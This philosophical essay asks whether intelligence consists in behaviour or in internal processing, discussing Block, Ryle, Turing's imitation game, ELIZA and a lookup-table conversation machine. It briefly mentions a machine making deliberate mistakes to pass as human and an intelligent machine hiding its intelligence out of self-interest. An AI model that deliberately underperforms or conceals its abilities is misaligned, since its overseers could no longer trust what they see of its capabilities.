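# Whether intelligence consists in what a system can do or in its internal states

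## What the question asks

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a person, an animal or a machine intelligent. Some hold that intelligence is the ability to act in the right ways across many situations. Others hold that it also depends on the internal processes that produce those actions. The two views rarely conflict in everyday life, because most things that act cleverly do so by thinking. They conflict over systems that might act cleverly without thinking, or think without acting cleverly.

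Two machines for multiplying illustrate the difference. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes one that works by repeated addition. Given 7 and 3, it sets a running total to zero and a counter to 3. It then takes one off the counter, adds 7 to the total, and repeats this until the counter reads zero. The total goes from 7 to 14 to 21, and the machine stops. A second machine could instead store a table of every product of two whole numbers below a thousand, a million entries in all, and answer by looking in the right row and column. Apart from how long they take, the two machines respond identically to every question in that range, even though only the first calculates its answers.

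Hardly anyone would call either machine intelligent, since multiplying is too narrow a skill. But suppose two machines that differed in the same way could each hold a conversation, plan a journey and explain a joke. One reasons its way to every reply, while the other looks up a reply that someone stored beforehand. Anyone who calls both intelligent places intelligence in what a system can do, while anyone who calls only the first intelligent thinks the internal process matters as well.

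### Having intelligence at all

"Intelligence" here means something like "the possession of thought or reason", the sense Block adopts in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the 1981 paper that did much to shape the present dispute. He sets aside the common comparative use, as when people say that one sister is more intelligent than the other or that a pupil scored above average on an intelligence test. That use compares things that everyone already counts as intelligent. An exam can rank thirty pupils without identifying what they all have that a thermostat lacks. Beating people at a task doesn't establish that a system has thought or reason either. A pocket calculator is better than every human at long division, but few people would infer that it reasons.

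The question is what makes something intelligent to any degree. It doesn't require a sharp line between the intelligent and the unintelligent. Infants and dogs, for example, may have some intelligence but not much.

Consciousness, meaning the capacity to have experiences, is a separate matter from intelligence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as independent in principle. A system might solve hard problems and feel nothing, and a simple organism might have vivid experience and little ability. The paper describes consciousness as being about "being" and intelligence as being about "doing". This separates the topics well enough, but taken literally it would assume from the start that intelligence consists in what a system can do.

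### Behaviour, repertoire, abstract path and internal state

A system's *behaviour* is what it does that an observer could record, including what it would do if its inputs were different. For example, an automatic door's behaviour includes both the fact that it opened for the postman this morning and the fact that it would have stayed shut for a falling leaf.

Describing behaviour often involves interpreting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* quotes the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn's objection that people post letters with many different movements, so no fixed list of movements amounts to posting a letter. We learn to interpret a range of movements as posting a letter. Block points out that the same motions can also be different actions, since the motions of a throw might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get the ants off. An observer who writes "threw the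 ball" has therefore already made a claim about the thrower's mind. This matters to anyone who hopes to define intelligence by behaviour alone, because a definition that mentions "sensible answers" explains one mental notion with another that is nearly the same.

A system's *repertoire* is every behaviour it can produce, whether or not it ever does. A pianist who knows forty pieces has all forty in her repertoire even on a day when she plays none. Block remarks that something can be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it, so no serious behavioural definition counts only what a system has done.

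An *abstract path* is a sequence of steps described by the positions it passes through in a problem, rather than by bodily movements or the mechanism that produces it. In an old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with the wolf or the cabbage. The farmer can take the goat over, return empty, take the wolf over, bring the goat back, take the cabbage over, return empty, and fetch the goat. A child pushing counters across a table and an adult writing letters on a page can both follow that path, although their movements differ and their mental processes may differ too.

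An *internal state* is a condition inside a system that, together with the input, determines what the system does next. A lamp with a pull-cord has two: switch on and switch off. Pulling the cord lights the lamp if the switch was off and darkens it if the switch was on, so an observer cannot predict the result from the pull alone. In the adding machine, the running total and the counter are internal states.

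### Disposition and capacity

A *disposition* is a fact about what a system would do given each input. Block writes it as a list of conditional statements, perhaps an infinite one, and each line has the form:

*if input i, output o.*

A fragile glass has a simple disposition to break when struck. A good arithmetic pupil has a more complex disposition, which pairs each sum with its answer. A disposition includes both a system's outputs and the circumstances that produce them, while a repertoire includes only the outputs. A parrot that says "good morning" at midnight therefore still has the phrase in its repertoire.

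A *capacity* is what a system would do given each input and suitable internal conditions, such as being awake and willing. The lines of its list are longer:

*if internal state s and input i, output o.*

The extra clause matters in cases such as paralysis. Curare is a poison that stops the muscles from responding to the nerves. If a mathematician has been paralysed with it and a machine is keeping her breathing, she will do nothing when someone asks her for seven times three. The statement "if someone asks her for seven times three, she answers 21" is now false of her, and so is every other statement of that form. She has lost the disposition to answer but not the capacity, because she would still answer 21 if her muscles were working and she wished to reply. Anyone who identified intelligence with the disposition would have to say that the drug had made her unintelligent, and that she will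 become intelligent again when it wears off.

There are now real medical cases. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man whose motor neuron disease had left him no muscle he could reliably use to communicate, not even those of the eyes. Surgeons placed two arrays of 64 electrodes in the movement areas of his brain. When the researchers asked him to attempt or imagine movements, they found no consistent signal. They then played him a tone whose pitch followed the firing of selected nerve cells, and he learned to raise it for "yes" and lower it for "no". He spelled about one character a minute by answering as a synthetic voice offered him groups of letters, then single letters.

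He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them. He asked for a head massage, goulash soup and a beer, and invited his four-year-old son to watch a film. He also proposed improvements to the spelling program, some of them in English because he knew that two of the researchers were not native German speakers.

Before the operation, this man would not have replied to any question, and neither would someone in a deep coma. If intelligence consisted only in dispositions to reply, the two would not have differed in intelligence. The training gave him a new ability, control of a tone, but it also revealed what he could not express before. He already knew German, how to compose a request, and which language would suit his reader.

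*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, a man with the same disease but less complete paralysis. His speech was severely impaired, though he could still make some sounds and facial movements. An implant turned his attempts at speaking into text. Over nearly two years he communicated 183,060 sentences, far more than in the earlier case, at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 92 per cent of them at least mostly correct, and he kept a full-time job. The decoder used a model of likely English word sequences, so some of the fluency came from the equipment, but it would be odd to credit the equipment with doing his job.

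Defenders of a behavioural definition reply to the case of paralysis that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, wanting to move is being disposed to move if able. The words "if able" stand in for the internal state *s*, so the reply replaces dispositions with capacities. The same change also covers a person who could answer well but refuses to, or who pretends to be stupid because it is advantageous.

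One drawback is that the definition now mentions conditions inside the system. Block accepts this because these conditions can be described without mentioning thoughts, in physiological terms or, for a machine, as fuses being intact. He also concedes that the idea is sketchy, because it does not settle which internal states may appear in the list. For example, an Englishman who knows no Chinese would answer questions in Chinese if his brain were in the state that years of study would have produced, but nobody would conclude that he has the capacity to answer in Chinese today. So *s* has to include conditions that let a system use an ability it already has, such as being awake or having the use of one's hands, and exclude conditions that would give it a new ability. Ordinary judgement is good enough to draw that line for paralysis, sleep and stubbornness, but drawing it in every case would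 take a theory.

### Evidence, sufficiency and constitution

People who connect intelligence with behaviour may be making any of three claims, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The mildest claim is that behaviour is our evidence for intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes this as behaviourism in a loose sense, an attitude rather than a doctrine. Someone with this attitude wants to see some difference in behaviour before accepting any hypothesis about a difference in mind. Hardly anyone objects to this. The strength of such evidence varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats one short success in conversation against an inexpert questioner as weak evidence, which further trials could quickly overturn, and many long successes against varied and skilled questioners as much stronger evidence.

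A stronger claim is that behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, so that anything with the right behaviour is intelligent. This is still not a definition. Speaking fluent Hungarian is sufficient for having a memory, since nobody could do it without one, but many creatures that have memories don't speak Hungarian. Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed judging machines by whether they can pass for human in typed conversation, seems to have claimed only sufficiency. According to the interpretation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought passing the test was sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and therefore not a definition of it.

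The boldest claim is that intelligence just is certain behaviour, or a disposition or capacity for it. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, illustrates what this kind of claim implies with an example about jealousy. We would normally suppose that Brad acts jealously because he feels jealous. But if his feeling jealous just is his tendency to act that way, it cannot cause the tendency, since nothing causes itself. Similarly, if a woman's intelligence just is her general ability to solve problems, it cannot be the cause of that ability.

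People easily confuse the claim that behaviour warrants attributing a belief with the claim that believing consists in behaviour, partly because of how they learn words for the mind. Parents teach a child to use "believes" and "wants" by pointing to what people do, so the conditions for using the words come to seem inseparable from conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly calls the step from the first claim to the second short and in some ways appealing. But the two claims are different. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence of infection but is not the infection itself. Block borrows a comparison from the linguist Noam Chomsky, for whom calling psychology a behavioural science is like calling physics the science of meter readings.

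Different counterexamples would refute different claims. If an unintelligent system could have all the right behavioural capacities, then behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence, and intelligence cannot consist in it. Behaviour could still be excellent evidence of intelligence, just as a banknote's appearance is good evidence of its value in a country with few forgers. An intelligent system that lacked the capacities would refute only the claim about constitution, because a sufficient condition does not have to be present in every case. The paralysed mathematician keeps her capacities, so her case refutes only the cruder version of that claim, which is about dispositions.

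### The three positions

*Behaviourism about intelligence* is the view that being intelligent is nothing more than having certain behavioural dispositions or capacities.

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and outputs.

Block uses *psychologism* to mean the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

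Behaviourism and psychologism contradict each other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what stands between stimulus and response is, for a behaviourist, "whatever works", so two conversing machines with the same capacities are either both intelligent or both unintelligent. Psychologism allows one to be intelligent and the other not, even if their replies match throughout. For example, one machine might reason while the other uses a lookup table to find a stored reply for the exact history of inputs so far. Psychologism requires only that at least one way of producing the behaviour not count as intelligent, not that an intelligent system think as humans do.

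Functionalism answers a slightly different question, about what makes something a belief, a desire or any other mental state, and it needs a further account of how such states add up to intelligence. For functionalists, as for behaviourists, what a system is made of doesn't matter. But functionalism defines mental states partly by their causal relations to one another, which are internal to the system and can differ between two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs. A functionalist can therefore agree with psychologism about the two machines.

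## The behavioural definition in Ryle and Turing

The best-known forms of the behavioural view of intelligence come from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) and Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, wanted to know what we mean when we call people shrewd or silly. Turing's aim was to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with one that people could settle by experiment.

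Philosophers usually count Ryle and Turing as behaviourists, though the word fits neither perfectly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle and like-minded philosophers often played down the label to distinguish themselves from the behaviourists of scientific psychology, such as B. F. Skinner. Turing may not have been defining intelligence.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle argues against a view he calls the intellectualist legend, which holds that every intelligent act involves first considering a suitable rule or principle and then putting it into practice. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks, and his cooking counts as clever because of that thinking.

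If a parrot happens to squawk a remark that a humorist would have made, the two remarks sound the same, but only the humorist's is witty. The legend is attractive because the wit seems to lie in something inaudible that the humorist did and the parrot didn't.

Ryle points out that people often act intelligently without being able to state any rule. Humorists can't give a recipe for jokes, and people avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of valid reasoning. These examples aren't decisive, because a defender can say that the considering happens too quickly for anyone to notice. So Ryle also argues that no such prior act, noticed or unnoticed, could be what makes acts intelligent:

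1. Considering a rule is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
2. According to the legend, people act intelligently only if they have first considered a rule, and done so intelligently.
3. So before considering the rule they must have intelligently considered how to consider it, and before that they must have done the same again, without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before starting to act, so nobody could ever act intelligently. But people do.

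In an earlier lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Ryle compares the legend to an economy that runs only on loans, where borrowing would be impossible because nobody had any money to begin with.

Examples make the regress clearer. A man about to swim out to someone who is drowning must think of a relevant moral principle, which already takes good sense, and then apply it. A soldier can accept every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still not see what any of them requires on the hillside in front of him. In the lecture, Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he still plays badly because he doesn't notice which maxim the position calls for or can't see how to use it. A further maxim about how to use maxims would only repeat the problem. Ryle concludes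 that the difference between sensible acts and silly ones is "not their parentage but their procedure".

### Skill as a disposition

For Ryle, the difference between intelligent and unintelligent behaviour lies in skill rather than in a hidden act. His example is a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after much rehearsal, at the right moment and where the children can see him. The audience admires the tumbling itself, as an exercise of skill. A camera can't record the skill separately, because a skill is a disposition and not an event, even a secret one inside the clown's head. A disposition is the wrong sort of thing to be either visible or hidden, just as a habit of talking loudly is neither loud nor quiet.

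Ryle thinks dispositions such as intelligence show themselves in many ways, so he warns against modelling them on the brittleness of glass, which shows itself in only one. Hardness shows itself in several: a hard object resists bending, rings when struck, hurts whoever bumps into it and makes a ball bounce. Human character shows itself in far more. Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* through many situations to convey her particular pride, because no single type of action amounts to it. The same is true of intelligence, so a critic can't refute Ryle by showing that there is no one thing that all intelligent people do.

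The behavioural definition also changes what counts as evidence that an act was intelligent. To judge whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by skill or luck, we can check whether he hits it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and whether his shots get closer after a miss, rather than ask what went on in his mind as he fired. His past record and the advice he gives the man beside him also count. A drunkard who happens to make a brilliant chess move gets no credit if most of his other moves break the rules and he wouldn't repeat this one in the same position.

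Ryle thinks intelligence requires more than reliable success. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but he calls neither intelligent. Intelligent people apply standards as well as meeting them, by which he means that they are ready to notice and correct their mistakes, build on their successes and learn from the example of others. He therefore distinguishes skills, which come from training, from habits, which come from drill. He thinks a habitual performance copies the one before it, whereas earlier attempts modify an intelligent performance. Recruits repeat a rifle movement until they could do it in their sleep, but nobody expects a soldier to read a map that way. Similarly, most of us walk along a pavement by habit, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark experiments as he goes and tends not to repeat a step that went wrong.

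Ryle describes two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication, one by rote while thinking about cricket and the other by working it out. Only the second boy is calculating. On Ryle's account, the difference has to lie in what else each boy could do, such as multiply numbers outside the tables he memorised or find a slip in someone else's working. The two multiplying machines differ in a similar way, since the one with the stored table fails once the numbers reach a thousand, while the one that adds can carry on. But if two systems matched in every such ability, Ryle would have no grounds for saying that only one of them was calculating.

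Ryle accepts that people think silently. A boy can do a sum in his head, aloud or on paper, and Ryle regards the choice as one of convenience. Strictly, this takes him beyond behaviour, since an observer can't record a silent sum. But he denies that everything else we do needs silent thinking behind it to be intelligent.

### Whether habits are copies

Huffermann (2024), in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, accepts Ryle's general approach but objects that he misjudged habit, because no action exactly copies an earlier one. The evidence comes from a study published in 1930, in which the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein analysed the movements of professional blacksmiths as they cut metal with a hammer and chisel. The hammer followed much the same path on each stroke, but the angles of the smiths' joints varied a good deal. The body can reach the same result in an enormous number of ways, and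 even practised smiths kept finding slightly different ones instead of settling on one best sequence of movements.

Ryle's example of a habit is also less rigid than his description of habits suggests. His habitual smoker doesn't smoke at funerals, and Huffermann asks why adjusting when one smokes to suit the occasion shouldn't count as an intelligent capacity. Huffermann concludes that habits and skills lie on one continuum of intelligence, which includes all animal behaviour.

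The blacksmiths are a counterexample to the claim that habitual acts are replicas. It is less clear that they show habits to be intelligent in Ryle's sense, because the movement of a joint can vary from stroke to stroke without the smith noticing a mistake or learning anything from it. Ryle could drop the word "replica" and treat the difference between habitual and intelligent acts as one of degree, so that people act more intelligently when they adjust to more kinds of circumstance and improve more from experience. He would then have no sharp boundary between the two, but a definition of intelligence doesn't need one.

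### Inner processes that are not acts of thinking

A more serious reply to the regress is that it starts only if whatever guides an intelligent act must itself be an intelligent act. An inner process might instead guide behaviour simply by happening.

Turing's paper describes a machine in which something like this occurs. A digital computer keeps a table of instructions in its store, and a part called the control makes the machine carry them out in order. Some instructions change that order, for instance by directing the control to a different instruction if a certain position in the store contains 0. The control is built to carry out instructions without first deciding whether to do so or applying a further rule about how, so the series of guiding processes stops with a mechanism that is neither clever nor stupid.

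Ryle had discussed a go-between of roughly this kind in his 1945 lecture. He argued that anything linking a principle to an action would have to respond to theory and also move the body. The legend treats these as incompatible, so the go-between would itself have to be divided into a part that contemplates, a part that executes and a part that links them, and so on for ever. The computer's control seems to be a counterexample, since it responds to a stored instruction and sets the machinery going without a smaller go-between inside it. Ryle could answer that obeying an instruction is not the same as applying it sensibly, as his example of the bad chess player shows. That is true, but it shows only that some inner processes fail to produce intelligence, and anyone who thinks inner processes matter can accept that.

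Some recent philosophers put the reply in terms of states rather than processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* quotes a formulation by John Bengson and Marc Moffett on which internal states of grasping propositions make the difference between what is intelligent and what is not. Someone can be in such a state without performing any act of considering, so no regress begins. The *Supplement* defends Ryle by arguing that this begs the question, because the dispute was about whether we mean such inner states when we call people intelligent.

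Jerry Fodor helped to found the modern theory of mental representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he acknowledged in 1975 that he was "in trouble" if it is a mistake to give mechanistic answers to conceptual questions, and he went to great lengths to answer Ryle. Julia Tanney has argued that his answers fail. Chess illustrates the difference between the two kinds of question. We can answer "What makes that a good chess move?" by describing the position on the board, without mentioning the player's brain, but "How did she find it?" needs an answer about the player. Ryle takes "What makes her intelligent?" to resemble the question about the move, while his opponents think a full answer must also explain how she manages to act intelligently.

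Ryle's regress argument refutes the intellectualist legend but not psychologism, because psychologism doesn't require the processing behind intelligent behaviour to consist of earlier acts of thought.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing begins with the question "Can machines think?" He proposes a game instead of studying how people ordinarily use the words, since that would turn the matter into an opinion poll. A man and a woman sit in a separate room from an interrogator, who asks them questions and receives typewritten answers. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

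Later in the paper a man plays opposite the machine, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, argues that the game between the man and the woman still has a purpose because it provides a baseline score for the machine.

The typewriter keeps physical abilities out of the contest. Turing doesn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Otherwise the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem and, when asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing later says that a machine playing well would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

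Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes. He did not intend this figure as a pass mark. His replacement question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often in one game as in the other.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in a 1949 lecture that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replies that, if this demand is taken to the extreme, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would hold for other people, so each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. Turing says that instead of arguing endlessly about this, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

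Turing adds that we already question people aloud to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it parrot-fashion. He imagines an examiner asking the author of a sonnet why a line compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The author answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner says "a winter's day" would, and the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the author replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing thinks that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer call it an easy contrivance. Like the soldier's later shots in Ryle, the follow-up questions test whether a success came from a more general ability.

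Turing's reply answers a demand for certainty better than a request for more evidence. Someone can doubt that conversation shows that a machine thinks without believing that only being the machine would show it. An examiner who suspects a candidate of cheating can look beyond the answers and check for an earpiece. Our convention that other people think also has support that a machine would lack, because we know that they have brains like ours and learnt to speak much as we did. Jefferson also confused the question of thinking with that of consciousness, which is what his talk of pleasure and grief concerns. Turing granted that there are mysteries about consciousness but didn't think that we must solve them before we can answer his question.

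### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

Many readers have taken Turing to be defining intelligence. Copeland cites the biographer Andrew Hodges and the psychologist Robert French, who both call the definition operational, meaning that it identifies a property with the result of a test. Being intelligent would then just mean passing the test if someone administers it. Block objects that this makes the test infallible by definition, so nobody could ask whether a machine that failed was intelligent but had failed for some irrelevant reason. To give behaviourists a better definition, he drops the judge and refers instead to a capacity to respond sensibly to any conversation.

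Turing's own remarks count against reading his test as a definition of thinking. He notes in 1950 that a man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. A machine might similarly do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet fail the game because it is very different from what a man does. Turing calls this objection very strong, and answers only that it needn't trouble us if some machine does succeed. Copeland concludes that Turing never meant passing to be necessary for thinking.

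A radio discussion two years later supports the same reading. Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite discussed whether calculating machines could be said to think. The BBC broadcast it on 14 January 1952 and, according to the Turing Digital Archive's catalogue entry for the script, *AMT/B/6*, again on 23 January. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the scripts, quotes Turing as saying "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". He saw no need to agree on one, and several listeners complained to the BBC that the programme hadn't given one.

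That leaves the weaker claim that passing is sufficient for thinking. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reads Turing this way, and so does Copeland, who adds that Turing needed the claim to hold only in the actual world. Such a claim can support a practical test but not a definition, which has to hold in every possible case. But McDermott quotes Turing's remark on the radio that asking whether machines could pass is "not the same as 'Do machines think'", only near enough for the purpose. Turing seems to have cared more about having a question people could usefully discuss than about the exact logical relation between the two questions.

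The philosopher James Moor interpreted Turing's imitation game inductively. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes his view, a machine's success in the game is evidence that it can imitate the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. Intelligence might then consist in something internal that we detect through conversation.

In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot rejects both the behaviourist and the inductive readings. She argues that they conflict with what Turing wrote in 1948 and said in 1952, and that they don't explain why he designed the game as he did. In 1948 Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and held that whether a machine thinks depends as much on us as on the machine. Proudfoot therefore treats intelligence as dependent on the observer's response, somewhat as one might call a thing red if it looks red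 to ordinary people in good light. Her formulation, quoted in Wheeler's *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), is that a thing is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game in the actual world.

This explains why the game includes a human judge, when a list of hard problems might have been enough. It also makes a machine's intelligence depend partly on the failings of judges. Block recalls a very simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Proudfoot's conditions exclude that case, because the program could rarely keep up the imitation under determined questioning. But if average interrogators became more suspicious, an unchanged machine could meet her conditions in one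 decade and not in the next. It would be strange to say that the machine had gone from clearly intelligent to doubtfully so.

Of these readings, the definitional one has the least support in Turing's words. So he probably didn't think intelligence consists in behaviour, even though his test inspired a behavioural definition of it.

### Fairness to unfamiliar minds

The behavioural view appeals to many people with no special interest in Ryle or computers because it seems fair. Turing joked on the radio that we aren't interested in the fact that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge. Likewise, being physically hard shouldn't disqualify a machine from counting as thinking. Proudfoot takes Turing's basic message to be that we shouldn't hold computers to a higher or different standard than people.

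Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, made a similar point in 1976 in a passage that Block quotes. He imagined a Martian who learnt to speak a human language, and a robot built to behave in just the ways essential to a speaker. Dummett held that we could attribute implicit knowledge of the language to either "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if their internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours. His claim is about knowing a language, but it extends naturally to intelligence. If the Martian explains, argues and jokes as well as we do, it seems arbitrary to deny that it is intelligent because its internal mechanisms differ from ours.

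Block agrees about the Martian, although he rejects behaviourism. In his version, we trade with the Martians, enjoy their films and write for their journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that the two species think by very different methods. The difference might be like that between two reasoning machines. One stores information as English sentences and draws inferences from them directly, which takes complicated rules. The other first translates each sentence into an artificial language that makes its logical form plain, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Block writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from such a discovery that the Martians had never been intelligent.

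The example shows that intelligence doesn't require our own way of thinking. Behaviourism also requires that any way of producing the behaviour would do, which doesn't follow. A mathematics teacher can accept proofs by different methods, including one she has never seen, and still give no marks for a copied proof. Psychologism can likewise accept many ways of producing the behaviour as intelligent while ruling out others.

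A behavioural test is not automatically fair, either. The imitation game ignores what a contestant is made of, but it penalises any contestant who doesn't talk like a human being. A Martian who reasoned brilliantly but knew nothing of human customs might lose to a much less intelligent human.

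## Thought experiments against the behavioural definition

Behaviourism was originally a view about the mind in general, and three objections persuaded most philosophers to give it up. Those objections concern belief, desire and pain, and Block argued in 1981 that they are much weaker against a behavioural definition of intelligence. He thought refuting that definition would take a different sort of example, so he described a machine that converses as well as a person by looking up every reply.

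### Wanting ice cream and hiding pain

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that a desire affects behaviour only in combination with other mental states. Suppose a behaviourist defines wanting an ice cream cone as a disposition to grasp one when offered. Someone who wants the cone won't take it if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if he would rather go without than owe the giver a favour. The behaviourist can add that the person must know it is ice cream and have no stronger desire to refuse it. But then the definition of one mental state refers to two others, and the definitions of those will also have to refer to mental states.

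Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. If they are possible, a disposition to wince and groan isn't necessary for pain. If there could also be perfect pretenders, who behave exactly as if they were in pain but feel nothing, the disposition isn't sufficient either.

People with severe paralysis can also be in pain without any disposition to show it. Block later described someone who is nearly blind and can do little more than blink. A list of everything she would do in response to what she sees would be short enough to program into an ordinary laptop. He used the example against a theory of visual experience, but a similar one can be made for intelligence. If she were also deaf, a laptop could match all her dispositions to respond, even while she was composing a novel in her head, but it could not match her capacities.

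A behaviourist can avoid these objections by defining intelligence directly, by how well a system responds. The objections do extend to intelligence if it consists in having beliefs and desires that change one another in the right ways, since intelligence then can't be defined by behaviour unless beliefs and desires can. Block finds this account of intelligence plausible but thinks it would be unfair to hold behaviourists to it. Ryle, for one, didn't regard mental states as causes, so he had no reason to define intelligence by their effects on one another.

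The three objections to that definition show only that a disposition to act intelligently isn't necessary for intelligence. An intelligent machine might lack the disposition because it believed that acting intelligently was not in its interest. To show that the disposition isn't sufficient, we would need a pretender with no intelligence who always acted intelligently, and it is hard to see how there could be one. Someone who feels no pain can groan convincingly if he knows how people in pain behave and badly wants to seem like one of them. But someone who wanted to give intelligent answers to every possible question would need intelligence to work out what they were.

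Defining intelligence as a capacity rather than a disposition already deals with paralysis and feigned stupidity. It also lets behaviourists escape the objections completely, since nobody without intelligence seems able to acquire the capacity by pretending.

### Taking the judge out of the test

The Turing test relies on a human judge, so its supporters do not have to specify what intelligent behaviour is. But judges can be wrong. They might fail an intelligent machine because they recognise its mechanical style. They can also be fooled by a machine with no intelligence, as people were by ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist.

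ELIZA ranks the key words it finds. In "My father is afraid of everybody", "father" ranks above "everybody", so the program responds with one of its questions about fathers. It swaps "you" and "I" to turn "You don't agree with me" into a question about why the speaker thinks so. It also stores sentences that contain "my" and returns to them when a later remark has no key word. If nothing else applies, it gives a stock line such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?"

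In 1991 the Boston Computer Museum held a contest modelled on Turing's test, and five of the ten judges classified a variant of ELIZA as human. Block, one of the referees, recalls that the rules forbade tricky questions but that most of the judges wouldn't have known how to ask one. The program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which excused odd replies. One judge exposed a weakness by typing a sentence that ended in "aren't you?" The program's rules for swapping pronouns couldn't handle this ending, so it replied with a garbled version of the judge's words.

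Requiring a judge who is good at thinking would make the definition use one mental notion to explain another, and even the best judges make mistakes. So Block removes the judge. He doubts that behaviourists can say in purely behavioural terms what makes a series of replies "sensible", but he grants for the sake of argument that they can. He can then test the definition of intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to give a sensible series of verbal responses to any series of verbal stimuli.

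Because the definition includes the word "any", it does not depend on a judge. A system must be able to respond sensibly to everything someone could type, not only to what a particular questioner thought to ask. ELIZA cannot do this, so it fails the definition no matter how many people it fools.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The basic idea of Block's machine is older than his paper. McDermott traces it to a passing remark in 1956 by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. That year McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a definition of thinking for machines must take account of "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". Block sketched a version of the machine in 1978 and gave the full argument in 1981. Stephen White came up with it independently in 1982, and by 1993 Frank Jackson was calling it Blockhead.

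Block's first version uses a list:

1. The programmers choose a length for the conversation, say an hour. There is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour, and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. The programmers go through every string of characters that someone could type in that time. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense.
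3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence.
4. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types out its fourth. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a specific person giving them. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions. Some strange replies also count as sensible, since nonsense may be the sensible response to a request for nonsense.

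A second version arranges the replies as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Below each reply they list everything the judge might type next, and they write one reply to each of those, and so on down. Because each position in the tree has only one reply, the judge's remarks are enough to determine the whole conversation. A small part of the tree might look like this, with arrows between the judge's successive remarks:

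| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| Explain general relativity | Ask my nephew, he's the professor |
| Explain general relativity → xyxyxy! | My nephew warned me that you might type some weird messages |
| Explain general relativity → xyxyxy! → What else did he say? | That I'd be home in time for supper |
| Explain general relativity → What does he say about it? | That it's all about falling |
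| Explain general relativity → What does he say about it? → What else did he say? | I stopped listening after that |

The first two replies are Block's, and the others are additions in the same style. Suppose the judge begins by asking about relativity. The machine finds that remark among the possible openings and types the reply below it. The judge then types "xyxyxy!", and the machine finds that string among the remarks listed under its last reply. When the judge asks "What else did he say?", the machine mentions supper. If the judge had taken the other route, the same question would have been at a different place in the tree, and the machine would have answered it differently.

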